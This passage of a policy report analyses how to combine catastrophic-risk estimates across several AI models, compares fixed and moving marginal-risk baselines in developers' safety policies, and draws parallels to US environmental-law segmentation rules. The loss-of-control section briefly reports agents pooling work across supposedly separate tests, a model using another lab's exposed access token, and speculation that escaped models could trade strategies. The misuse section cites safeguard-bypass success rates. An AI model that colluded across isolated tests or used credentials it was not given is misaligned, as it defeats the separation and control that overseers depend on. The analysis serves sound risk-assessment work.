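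They consider the first condition questionable because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous one. They also question the second, though they think switching is probably easy in most cases. The main exception is switching from a closed model to an open-weight one, which may require the attacker to find computing power and set the model up.

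Suppose the risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year if every would-be attacker could use a dangerous model, but a fifth of them don't know about the existing model or can't run it. The existing model then carries a risk of 0.8 in 10,000 a year. A second model that all of them know about and can easily use raises the total to 1 in 10,000. The second model adds only 0.2 in 10,000, although an assessment of it alone would put its risk at 1 in 10,000.

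Williams and colleagues, citing Jones and colleagues, think the third condition is unlikely to hold. That judgment seems a little strong for the case they describe. The gains in the cited experiment came mostly from pairing a capable model that refused with a weaker one that complied. Attackers have less to gain from splitting a task between two equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, since they can use either one for the whole task. The two models could still have different strengths, such as biology and writing software, but Jones and colleagues mainly tested a different mechanism.

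A second model can also help an attacker in ways the three conditions don't cover, such as by offering another chance to get past safeguards. The *Second Key Update* of the International AI Safety Report cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If that held for each of two models and the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried both would succeed with at least one about 75% of the time. If the same attacks worked on both models or on neither, the second model would not improve the attacker's chances. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes research in which attacks designed for one model also defeated others with a similar structure, so real cases probably fall between these two extremes.

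Adding up the misuse risks of several models usually overstates the total when the models are interchangeable, because the same attackers are included in each model's estimate. It can understate the total when the models have different strengths.

### Accidents

The risk of accidents depends more on how much people use AI than on how many models there are. Williams and colleagues expect risks such as bad health advice and harm to users' mental health to grow with the number of people exposed. By contrast, an attacker who already has one dangerous model may gain nothing from another.

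A second model adds to this risk if it brings in new users or leads existing ones to use AI more. If a model with 100 million users gets an equally faulty competitor that also has 100 million users, half of them drawn from the first model, the number of people exposed rises from 100 million to 150 million. If people use both models in the same way, the expected number of victims also rises by half. This holds even if the accidents share a cause, because expected numbers add up whether or not the accidents are independent. A shared cause does affect when people are harmed. Separate errors would produce a steady stream of small harms, which is unlikely to count as a catastrophe, while a fault in an update might harm many users on the same day, which likely would.

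A rare accident becomes likely with enough use. In tests, the firm Irregular found incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, and the runs were independent once the faulty setup was in place, the chance of at least one incident would be about 10% in 1,000 runs and 95% in 30,000. A developer that tested a model a few hundred times would probably see no incidents, and its customers might then run it millions of times. Assessors therefore have to assume an amount of use when they estimate the risk of an accident, and update the estimate as use grows.

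### Loss of control

Williams and colleagues think a second risky model is more likely to increase the total risk for loss of control than for any other category. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, they write, two could double the probability. If the models fail independently, the total is 1.99%, which is almost exactly double. If both have the same flaw in their training and nothing else can go wrong, the total stays at 1%.

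The combined risk could also exceed 2% if the models made each other more dangerous. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code or strategies. Escape on that scale remains speculative, but there were smaller examples of such interaction in 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in a UK government test, one of its models had used an access token that another lab's AI agent had left exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents pooled their work across tests that were supposed to be separate, which made them far more capable than any one of them might have been alone. Agents can be copies of the same model, so even an assessor of a single model has to consider whether its copies could make each other more dangerous.

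In an extreme example of overdetermination from an online debate about marginal risk, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses humans. The first to succeed decides everyone's fate, and its system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the risk of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, the chance of success is 96% and the risk is 86.4%, so the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points. Each of the three could claim 2.88 points as its own marginal risk, yet together these add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total.

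This result depends on the high chance of success, which makes two developers almost certain to build the system even without the third. If each had a 1% chance of success instead, the risk would be 1.79% with two developers and 2.67% with three. The third developer would then account for about one-third of the total, as simple addition suggests.

The example also assumes that the first system determines the outcome, so a safe one prevents later unsafe ones. If a safe first system didn't prevent them, and each system had its own independent chance of being safe, the risk would be 97.8% with three developers and 92.2% with two. But if all the developers used the same safety method, with a 10% chance that it worked for all of them and a 90% chance that it worked for none, the risk would be 89.28% and 86.4%, the same as under the very different assumption that the first system determines the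 outcome.

Finally, the example assumes that the chance of a safe system stays at 10% however many developers compete. If a third developer made everyone hurry and cut that chance to 5%, the risk would rise to 94.24%. The third developer would then add 7.84 percentage points, nearly three times as much as in the original example, mostly by making the other two more dangerous.

### What an assessor must state before adding risks

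Before adding risk figures for several models, even ones that cover the same harm and period, an assessor must state whether each figure describes the model alone or alongside the others in service. The assessor must also name the flaws that the models might share and estimate how much of each figure comes from them. The total for misuse depends on how many attackers are counted in more than one model's figure, and the total for accidents depends on how much use is new rather than moved from another model. The assessor also needs a date after which each model no longer adds to the total or, if copies can't be recalled, a reason to think that people will stop using them.

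Assessors often won't know how much the risks overlap. They can then report a range from the largest single risk to the sum, and compare the sum with the limit to avoid understating the danger. If the models were tested separately, the sum leaves out risks from combinations of models, which need their own estimate. For the ten models at 1 in 10,000 each, a complete statement might give a range of 1 to 10 in 10,000, a best estimate of 5.5 in 10,000 assuming that half of each risk is shared, and a list of untested combinations.

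## What happens when a model is judged against models already released?

When attackers can use either of two equally dangerous models, each has zero marginal risk compared with a world that contains the other. Several AI companies have safety policies that allow this comparison. Under such a policy, a developer may weaken its safeguards because a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones.

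### Fixed and moving baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and it stays fixed. (The label is loose, since OpenAI released GPT-4 that year.) A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one.

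The Frontier Model Forum describes much the same choice, though it uses "marginal risk" only for comparisons with a moving baseline. It says fixed baselines are consistent and provide a clear benchmark. But a developer that keeps to a fixed baseline could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that any developer could keep to one for long without industry-wide or international standards.

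A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. If DNA synthesis became much cheaper between 2023 and 2028, the risk of a biological attack would rise with or without AI, and an assessor who compared 2028 with 2023 would attribute the whole increase to AI. Comparing 2028 with a hypothetical 2028 without modern AI would avoid this mistake, but nobody can observe that scenario.

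The Forum's main concern about moving baselines is "risk creep", in which many models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a great deal. An irresponsible developer could also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

A company can use a fixed baseline at one stage and a moving baseline at another. The Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but allowed for competitors' models when deciding which safeguards to require. Newer policies also use fixed baselines. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers work that would have required a world-leading specialist if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. One threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is based on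 how much more a model helps novices than the tools of 2021 did. These thresholds determine whether a model counts as dangerous, but a company can still use a moving baseline when it decides what to do about the danger.

Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They recommend that developers name the baseline, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Naming the baseline would take almost no effort, but reducing the aggregate risk is much harder, because one developer cannot do it alone and a figure measured against a post-AI baseline does not show when the aggregate has become too high.

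### An example with two developers

Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack was 10 in 10,000 a year before modern AI. Two developers then release models that are equally useful to attackers. Any attacker can use either model, and having both is no better than having one. The annual risk rises to 15 in 10,000, and it would be the same if only one of the models existed.

| Comparison | Annual risk added |
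|---|---|
| Either model alone, against the earlier world | 5 in 10,000 |
| Either model, against a world with the other | 0 |
| Both models together, against the earlier world | 5 in 10,000 |

If a regulator limits marginal risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, both models fail when compared with the world before either was released, and both pass when each is compared with a world that already has the other. The figure of zero in the second comparison is correct, because a developer that withdrew only its own model would not reduce the risk. A government that could withdraw both models would reduce it by 5 in 10,000 a year.

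The order of release also matters. No comparable model has been released before the first developer's, so that model adds 5 in 10,000 on either baseline and fails. Once that model is released, the second developer's model passes against a post-AI baseline. A limit of this kind therefore stops a careful developer from releasing first, but doesn't stop one that follows a careless developer. The first developer's model would also pass if the developer reassessed it after the second model came out.

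The limit might not restrain anyone if developers also count the models they expect from competitors. If each developer in the example assumes that the other will go ahead, both calculate a marginal risk of zero before either model exists. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting expected models could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

Safeguards raise the same problem. Suppose strong safeguards on both models would cut the added risk from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but strong safeguards on only one would leave it at 5 in 10,000 because attackers would switch to the other. The first developer to add safeguards would not reduce the risk, and the second would reduce it by 4 in 10,000. If both models started with strong safeguards, the first developer to drop them would add 4 in 10,000 and the second would add nothing.

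### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The evidence is clearer for some than for others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section titled "Marginal risk", and Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which may include competitors' models.

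Anthropic's position has changed several times. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic would be "small". It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and make the case to the US government for regulation. Judging whether a developer is about to pass a threshold requires a forecast, so this clause was open to the problem that Koessler and colleagues describe.

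In the current version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

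If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports cover both overall and marginal risk, so Anthropic can use them to signal concern about industry-wide risk. These disclosure duties are stricter than those in the old clause. But Anthropic gives no figure for a "high" industry-wide risk, and it decides for itself whether the duties apply.

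For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on competitors. It will delay development if necessary in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation applies if even one competitor has a comparable model and cannot make that argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

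OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, share information to support its judgment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

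The last condition limits how far OpenAI's standards could fall, but the limit depends on the least careful developer. If that developer's safeguards stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI's would have to stop only slightly more than half, as long as the other conditions held.

The clause still appears to be in force. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework's chapter on assessing and reducing risk, however, contains no clause about competitors.

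Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, which lets it lower the recommended security against theft of a model's weights if the model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model if an equivalent is easier to get.

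Google DeepMind's September version is less of a departure from the February version than Stelling and colleagues suggest. They say it allows the company to justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors, and that the February version contained no such provision. But the Frontier Model Forum had already quoted a related clause from the February version that allowed lower security if comparable models were widely available and had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. The new wording does replace the condition about harm with one about competitors' weaker security.

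Meta seems to have moved the other way. Under its February 2025 policy, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Neither model in the example above would have reached it. Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* refers instead to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Both models could meet that test, since a model can contribute substantially to an attack that another model could also have enabled.

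### The case for comparing with current models

One argument for assessing marginal risk is that it is easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little evidence about their probability. But if two models perform equally well on every test of dangerous biology, an assessor can conclude that the second probably adds little risk, without knowing whether the risk from the first is 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000.

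Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that would replace an existing process. An assessor may be able to compare the two even if the true outcomes of both are delayed, expensive to collect or unknowable, and even if people consider the old process safe only by convention. But finding two systems equally risky doesn't show that either is safe, and a regulator can't work out the total risk from differences alone.

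Ease of measurement also isn't a reason to prefer a post-AI baseline to a pre-AI one. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, compared using LLMs and the internet with using the internet alone, which is close to a pre-AI baseline.

A stronger argument is that marginal risk measures how much a decision changes the risk. In the two-developer example, withdrawing one model would leave its users worse off and prevent no attacks. A developer that looked only at the absolute risk of 5 in 10,000 might withdraw the model anyway and wrongly think it had made the world safer.

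Anthropic extends this argument to the whole industry. It says it rewrote its policy because of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted together but no one gains much by acting alone. If one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

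When explaining the change, Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it also contained the exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, so the commitment was not quite as unconditional as Anthropic now suggests.

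The two-developer example directly implies that one developer's restraint may not lower total risk. The claim that restraint could make the world less safe is much more speculative. It depends on how much the developer's safety research helps and how competitors would respond if the developer stayed in the race. If its presence made them hurry, as in the earlier three-developer example, continuing could add more risk than the research removed.

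Companies may have a commercial motive too. Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards take time and money, so a company may not want to maintain them when its competitors don't. They add that good safety can be an advantage, because it attracts customers and staff, prepares a company for future regulation, and protects its reputation after an incident.

Marginal risk has precedents in other industries. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works if the existing systems are acceptably safe, which nobody has established for frontier AI. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

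*Marginal Risk is BS*, an online essay, rejects marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares an AI developer to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. But a correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse the laboratory. If a second laboratory is equally careless and their accidents are independent, closing the first would still cut the total risk by 0.99 percentage points a month, nearly all of the first laboratory's absolute risk. Marginal risk is much lower than absolute risk only when another developer's model would have led to the same catastrophe anyway. The essay's objection is therefore more convincing against companies that assume this without evidence than against the concept itself.

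### How safety standards could fall

A company needs to know a lot about a competitor before it can rely on such a comparison. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps, the first of which is to determine whether the competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold. This is hard even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it still hadn't determined whether the model definitely needed them. A competitor's published test results may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. It could help for companies to evaluate each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but both companies have to agree.

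Next, the company has to judge whether the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

Finally, the company has to show that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. That depends on whether the models' risks overlap, as the previous section explained, and on what counts as a meaningful increase. OpenAI did not put a number on "meaningfully", nor did Anthropic on "small", the word it used previously.

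Mistakes in these judgments can increase risk or waste money. If a developer in the two-developer example wrongly concludes that its competitor has weak safeguards and drops its own, it adds 4 in 10,000 a year to the risk instead of nothing. If it makes the opposite mistake, it pays for safeguards that do little good. Commercial pressure favors the first mistake because dropping safeguards saves money.

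Even if every company judged its competitors correctly, Williams and colleagues see two ways standards could erode. In one, a single developer abandons a safety norm and the others quickly lower their safeguards to stay competitive. The least responsible developer then sets the standard for the industry. In the example, the first developer to drop its safeguards adds 4 in 10,000 to the risk, and a correct assessment would show this. But if that developer skips the assessment or ignores the result, all the others can follow and be assessed as adding no risk. After that, no single developer can bring the risk back down by restoring its own safeguards.

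Risk can also build up more slowly, through many small changes. Suppose five companies each weaken their safeguards slightly once a year, and each change adds 0.4 in 10,000 to the annual risk. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 for any one change, all the changes pass, because each company compares its change only with the situation just before it. After three years, fifteen such changes have added 6 in 10,000. If the same limit applied to the total increase over a fixed baseline, the third change would fail, because it would bring the total to 1.2 in 10,000. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think it is especially plausible if no regulator monitors the total.

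So far, the evidence for both dynamics is theoretical. Williams and colleagues consider them possible but do not describe a case of either. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that shifting baselines could hide a rise in absolute risk, but they cite Alaga and Chen for the point, so their warning is not independent support.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests, as one remedy, that developers commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. If "current" meant the standards on a fixed date, the commitment would rule out any later decline, but it would also continue to allow whatever risk existed on that date. If it meant the standards at the time of each decision, one careless developer could still lower the baseline for everyone else.

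Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need ways to coordinate. They also argue that an explicit risk tolerance would let outsiders see when a company weakened its standards. Every policy they reviewed scored below 25% on defining one. A company that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's can therefore say that the added risk is small, but not whether the total risk is still acceptable.

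The law may also give companies a reason not to rely on competitors' behavior. Some courts would hold every mining company in the earlier asbestos example liable, so none could excuse its failure to protect the worker by pointing out that the others failed too.

Williams and colleagues think an AI company could be especially exposed to liability if it recognized a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the jurisdiction. But a company that followed OpenAI's clause would have publicly announced that it was weakening its safeguards, making it easier for a victim to prove that it knew about the risk.

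## How does environmental law treat a project that is split into parts?

In the previous section's example, fifteen small cuts to safeguards each stayed within the limit on risk added by a single cut, but together they added far more than that limit. Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for half a century, mostly in disputes over roads, pipelines and factories. Lawyers call it segmentation, which means dividing one project into parts so that each part escapes a review or limit that would apply to the whole. The tests that courts and regulators developed to prevent it are a natural model for judging a series of AI releases, but in the United States the best-known ones have lost much of their force since 2025.

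### Why a builder might split a road

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. If an agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it first writes a fairly short environmental assessment. A finding of no significant impact ends the review. Otherwise the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which describes the effects in detail and compares the project with alternatives. An agency that has studied the harm properly may still decide that the benefits outweigh it, because NEPA doesn't forbid harmful projects.

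Suppose a builder wants a 40-mile road that would destroy 200 acres of wetland. The agency reviewing it would probably consider that impact significant and prepare an environmental impact statement. If the builder instead applies for five 8-mile roads that each destroy 40 acres, the agency might find that none of them has a significant impact. The builder would save time and money, and nobody would have compared the whole route with alternative routes.

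Splitting the road can also lock in its route. Once four of the five stretches exist, the last one has to connect them, so even a thorough review of it comes too late to move the road. But builders can have honest reasons for working in stages, such as uncertain funding or demand, and a first stretch may be worth building even if the others are never built. A rule against segmentation has to distinguish these cases from a single road presented as several projects.

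### The American tests

For most of NEPA's history, the main rules came from the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body in the White House. Its 1978 regulations required agencies to consider three kinds of related actions together. Actions were "connected" if one triggered another, if one could not proceed without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. "Cumulative" actions were proposals whose combined impacts were significant, so two unrelated mines on the same river could be cumulative without being connected. "Similar" actions shared some other feature, such as timing or location, that made a joint review useful.

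The regulations also required agencies to count cumulative effects, meaning a project's impact added to the impacts of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever was responsible for them. An agency might therefore have to count the effects of a neighboring factory even if it had no reason to review the factory and its own project together.

Federal highway regulations have a separate test with three conditions. First, a road project must have logical end points and be long enough for a broad look at its effects. Second, it must have independent utility, meaning it would be usable and worth the money even if nobody built any other roads in the area. A bypass between two existing highways would normally qualify, but a bridge that ends in a field would not. Third, the project must not restrict the alternatives for other foreseeable projects.

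Courts have used similar factors outside highway cases. When planners abandoned a large subway project in favor of a shorter line, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, allowed a review of the shorter line alone. In a highway case, about widening 16 miles of Interstate 270 in Maryland, the same court pointed out that every part of a highway network helps traffic on the other parts, so no road would ever have independent utility if such mutual benefits made projects inseparable.

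### A logging road and a pipeline

In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service planned to build a logging road into the Jersey Jack area of the Nezperce National Forest in Idaho, but its environmental assessment covered only the road. According to a case summary by AASHTO, an association of state transportation officials, the Forest Service found no significant impact and then wrote separate assessments for two timber sales that would use the road. Neither timber sale assessment examined the combined effects of the road and the sales.

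The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reasoned that the timber sales could not go ahead without the road and that the Forest Service would not build the road without the sales. The Forest Service therefore had to prepare an impact statement covering both before it could build the road (Environmental Law Reporter, *Thomas v. Peterson*, 1985). Hapke's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) describes the ruling as the first by an appeals court on the council's rules about connected actions and cumulative effects.

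Under the same test that connected the logging road to the timber sales, a road can also be separate from the project it serves. Perkins Coie's *The Importance of Independence* (2015) discusses a wind farm on 12,000 acres of private land in California, whose developer wanted an access road across federal land. The Ninth Circuit did not treat the road and the wind farm as connected, because the developer could have reached the site over private land instead.

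*Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), a D.C. Circuit case, is closer to the example of the five short roads. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves interstate gas pipelines. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company upgraded the eastern part of a line from Pennsylvania to New Jersey in four projects, each with its own application. FERC assessed the third project, which covered 40 miles of new pipe in five pieces, without considering the other three, and found no significant impact. At the time, the first project was under construction and the applications for the second and fourth were pending. The opponents said the third project cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four together permanently deforested 628.

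FERC argued that each upgrade added capacity for which the company had signed separate contracts. The court answered that the company could have found customers for the capacity added by a hundred yards of pipe, so contracts alone could not show independent utility. All the gas entered at one end and passed through every new section, with no branches. FERC did not claim that the end points were logical, only that no others would have been more logical. The court said this reasoning would have let FERC approve the pipeline one foot at a time.

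The projects also depended on each other financially. The first upgrade added about 130 miles of pipe and 350,000 units of daily capacity. The third added 40 miles and 636,000 units, almost six times as much capacity per mile, because the earlier work had made expansion cheap. The company cited this when it applied to combine the two projects' costs in its rates.

The court gave great weight to timing. If the company had finished the first upgrade a decade earlier, the gap would have supported treating the upgrades as independent. The company said it had not planned all four upgrades when it began the first. The court accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant, because FERC could see how the upgrades fitted together by the time it reviewed the third. The court sent the case back to FERC to reconsider both segmentation and cumulative effects.

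In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Janice Rogers Brown, one of the three judges, agreed with the other two only about cumulative effects. She noted that several of the projects were already complete, so the segmentation ruling could lead only to a more thorough analysis of their combined impact. This is a weakness of reviewing segmentation after the fact. The court could order FERC to study all four upgrades, but by then a study could do little to change the route.

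### No overall plan, no overall review

The rule against segmentation applies to proposed projects. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single impact statement on coal development in the Northern Great Plains. The federal government controlled much of the coal and was considering individual leases and mining plans. It had also prepared an impact statement for its national leasing program and was studying development in the region.

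The Supreme Court held that NEPA did not require a regional statement, because no agency had proposed a regional program. A study of possible development was not a proposal, and neither was a collection of separate mines. *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) notes that the court also rejected a D.C. Circuit approach that would have required agencies to start work on a statement once a program seemed imminent, even if they denied planning one.

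The same judgment requires an agency to consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have cumulative effects on a region. The duty thus depends on what applicants have submitted and when. A company that files four applications at once is more likely to face combined review than one that waits for each approval before filing the next, even if both end up building the same thing.

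An agency can also have a program without a regional plan. *Comprehensive Planning Under NEPA* describes a D.C. Circuit ruling, three years before *Kleppe*, on the Atomic Energy Commission's research into a new type of nuclear reactor. The court required the Commission to assess the cumulative effects of the whole program, in addition to writing a separate statement for each test facility. The case differed from *Kleppe* because the program already existed and had its own goals.

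### The Supreme Court's change of course in 2025

Two events in 2025 weakened the American tests. In January, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that directed the Council on Environmental Quality to issue binding regulations. The council concluded that it might lack the power to bind other agencies without the order, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all its NEPA rules, effective April 11. After a comment period, a final rule of January 8, 2026, confirmed the withdrawal without changes. Connected, cumulative and similar actions therefore no longer have a government-wide definition.

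In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The federal board that approves railways prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The board noted that the line would lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyze either effect. The D.C. Circuit threw out the board's approval for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed. All eight justices who took part agreed on the outcome, and five of them joined the main opinion.

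The opinion gives two reasons. The first is that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of a review. The second is that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, particularly if the agency doesn't regulate them. This holds even if those projects are foreseeable, or nobody would build them without the railway.

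The railway was not a case of segmentation, because other companies would do the drilling and refining, and other authorities would approve that work. The opinion describes a gray area for projects that are interrelated and close together in time and place, such as a ski resort and the housing built next door at the same time. Such projects may or may not form a single project within the agency's authority, and even in these cases courts should accept any reasonable line the agency draws. The four pipeline upgrades, which all came before FERC within a few years, would fall in this gray area.

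Later courts have read the decision broadly. In *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that a pipeline and the power plant it would supply were not connected actions, because FERC has no authority over power plants. The court added that any error on this point would have been harmless, since the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility building the plant, had already studied the two projects together in its own impact statement.

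*Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC* (2025) went further, because FERC had authority over both parts. A pipeline company had replaced some compressors under a rule that exempts replacements from further environmental review. The new compressors had about 6,000 more horsepower than the old ones, but the company could at first use them only up to the old capacity. When the company then applied to expand the pipeline's capacity, FERC left the replacements out of its environmental review. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, acknowledged that the two steps were interdependent but upheld FERC's decision. It repeated the rule that agencies should not divide a project artificially, but said the Supreme Court had warned against the approach taken in *Delaware Riverkeeper* when an agency has drawn a manageable line.

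The trend continued in 2026. In *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. U.S. Forest Service* (2026), opponents of a copper mine said the government should have calculated the combined effect on groundwater of the mine and a planned 275-square-mile housing development. The government had modeled the part of the development with a proven water source and described the rest in words. The Ninth Circuit found that this was probably enough. It was deciding only whether the opponents were likely to win, but its reasoning would make such claims hard to win. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that a district court also ruled in March 2026 that the Forest Service didn't have to consider nationwide carbon emissions when it reviewed a timber project.

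NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 32 NEPA decisions by federal appeals courts in 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright. A related NAEP presentation reports that four cases involved segmentation or connected actions and that agencies won all four. Four cases is a small sample, but the outcomes fit the reasoning in the judgments.

### Which tests survive

The following table covers federal law in the United States.

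| Test | Authority | Position after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, cumulative and similar actions | The council's 1978 regulations | The council has withdrawn the definitions. They can still matter for reviews completed while they were in force. |
| No artificial division of one project | Court decisions interpreting NEPA | Courts still recognize the rule but defer to an agency's reasonable definition of the project. |
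| Joint review of related proposals pending before one agency | *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* | The Supreme Court has not overruled it, though *Seven County* gives agencies more room to treat proposals as separate. |
| Logical end points, independent utility and open alternatives | Highway regulations, with similar factors in court decisions | The council's withdrawal did not repeal the highway rule. The transportation agencies revised their regulations in July 2025, so a new road project falls under the revised text. |
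| Effects of separate projects | *Seven County* | An agency may study them but generally doesn't have to. |

Agencies are now replacing the council's rules with their own procedures, so the answer may vary from one to another. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026) reports that, under the council's nonbinding guidance of September 2025, agencies only have to consider the "proposed action at hand". *NEPAs Shrinking Horizon* points out that *Seven County* makes analysis of separate projects optional. An agency can therefore still examine a whole series of projects, but opponents will find it much harder to make an unwilling agency do so.

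### Speculation and delay

The main objection to combined review is that it makes agencies guess about projects that may never happen and delays useful ones. *Seven County* endorses much of this objection. Its main opinion argues that lawsuits have led cautious agencies to write ever longer reports, that fewer projects get built as a result, and that opponents have used NEPA even against wind and solar farms. The Utah railway was approved in December 2021, but construction had not begun when the Supreme Court ruled three and a half years later. Congress had already responded to complaints about delay in 2023 by setting general limits of 150 pages and two years for an impact statement.

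Earlier courts took the point seriously but gave a different answer. In the 1973 reactor case, the D.C. Circuit said that agencies need not foresee the unforeseeable but must make reasonable forecasts. In *Thomas*, the Forest Service argued that the timber sales were too uncertain to analyze. The Ninth Circuit replied that if the sales were certain enough to justify building the road, they were certain enough to include in the road's environmental review. This argument is strong whenever a builder relies on later stages to justify the first one, but it doesn't help with projects that other people might build.

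The objection is therefore much more convincing for the Utah railway than for the New Jersey pipeline. Nobody knew which refineries would take the railway's oil or where companies would drill, whereas FERC already had the plans for the other pipeline upgrades. Combined review can also save work, since one study of four adjoining pipelines can describe the same forest once instead of four times. *Seven County* does not estimate how much delay comes from combining projects and how much from long reports and lawsuits in general, so the case for reviewing related applications separately is weaker than the case for shorter reviews.

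### California and the European Union

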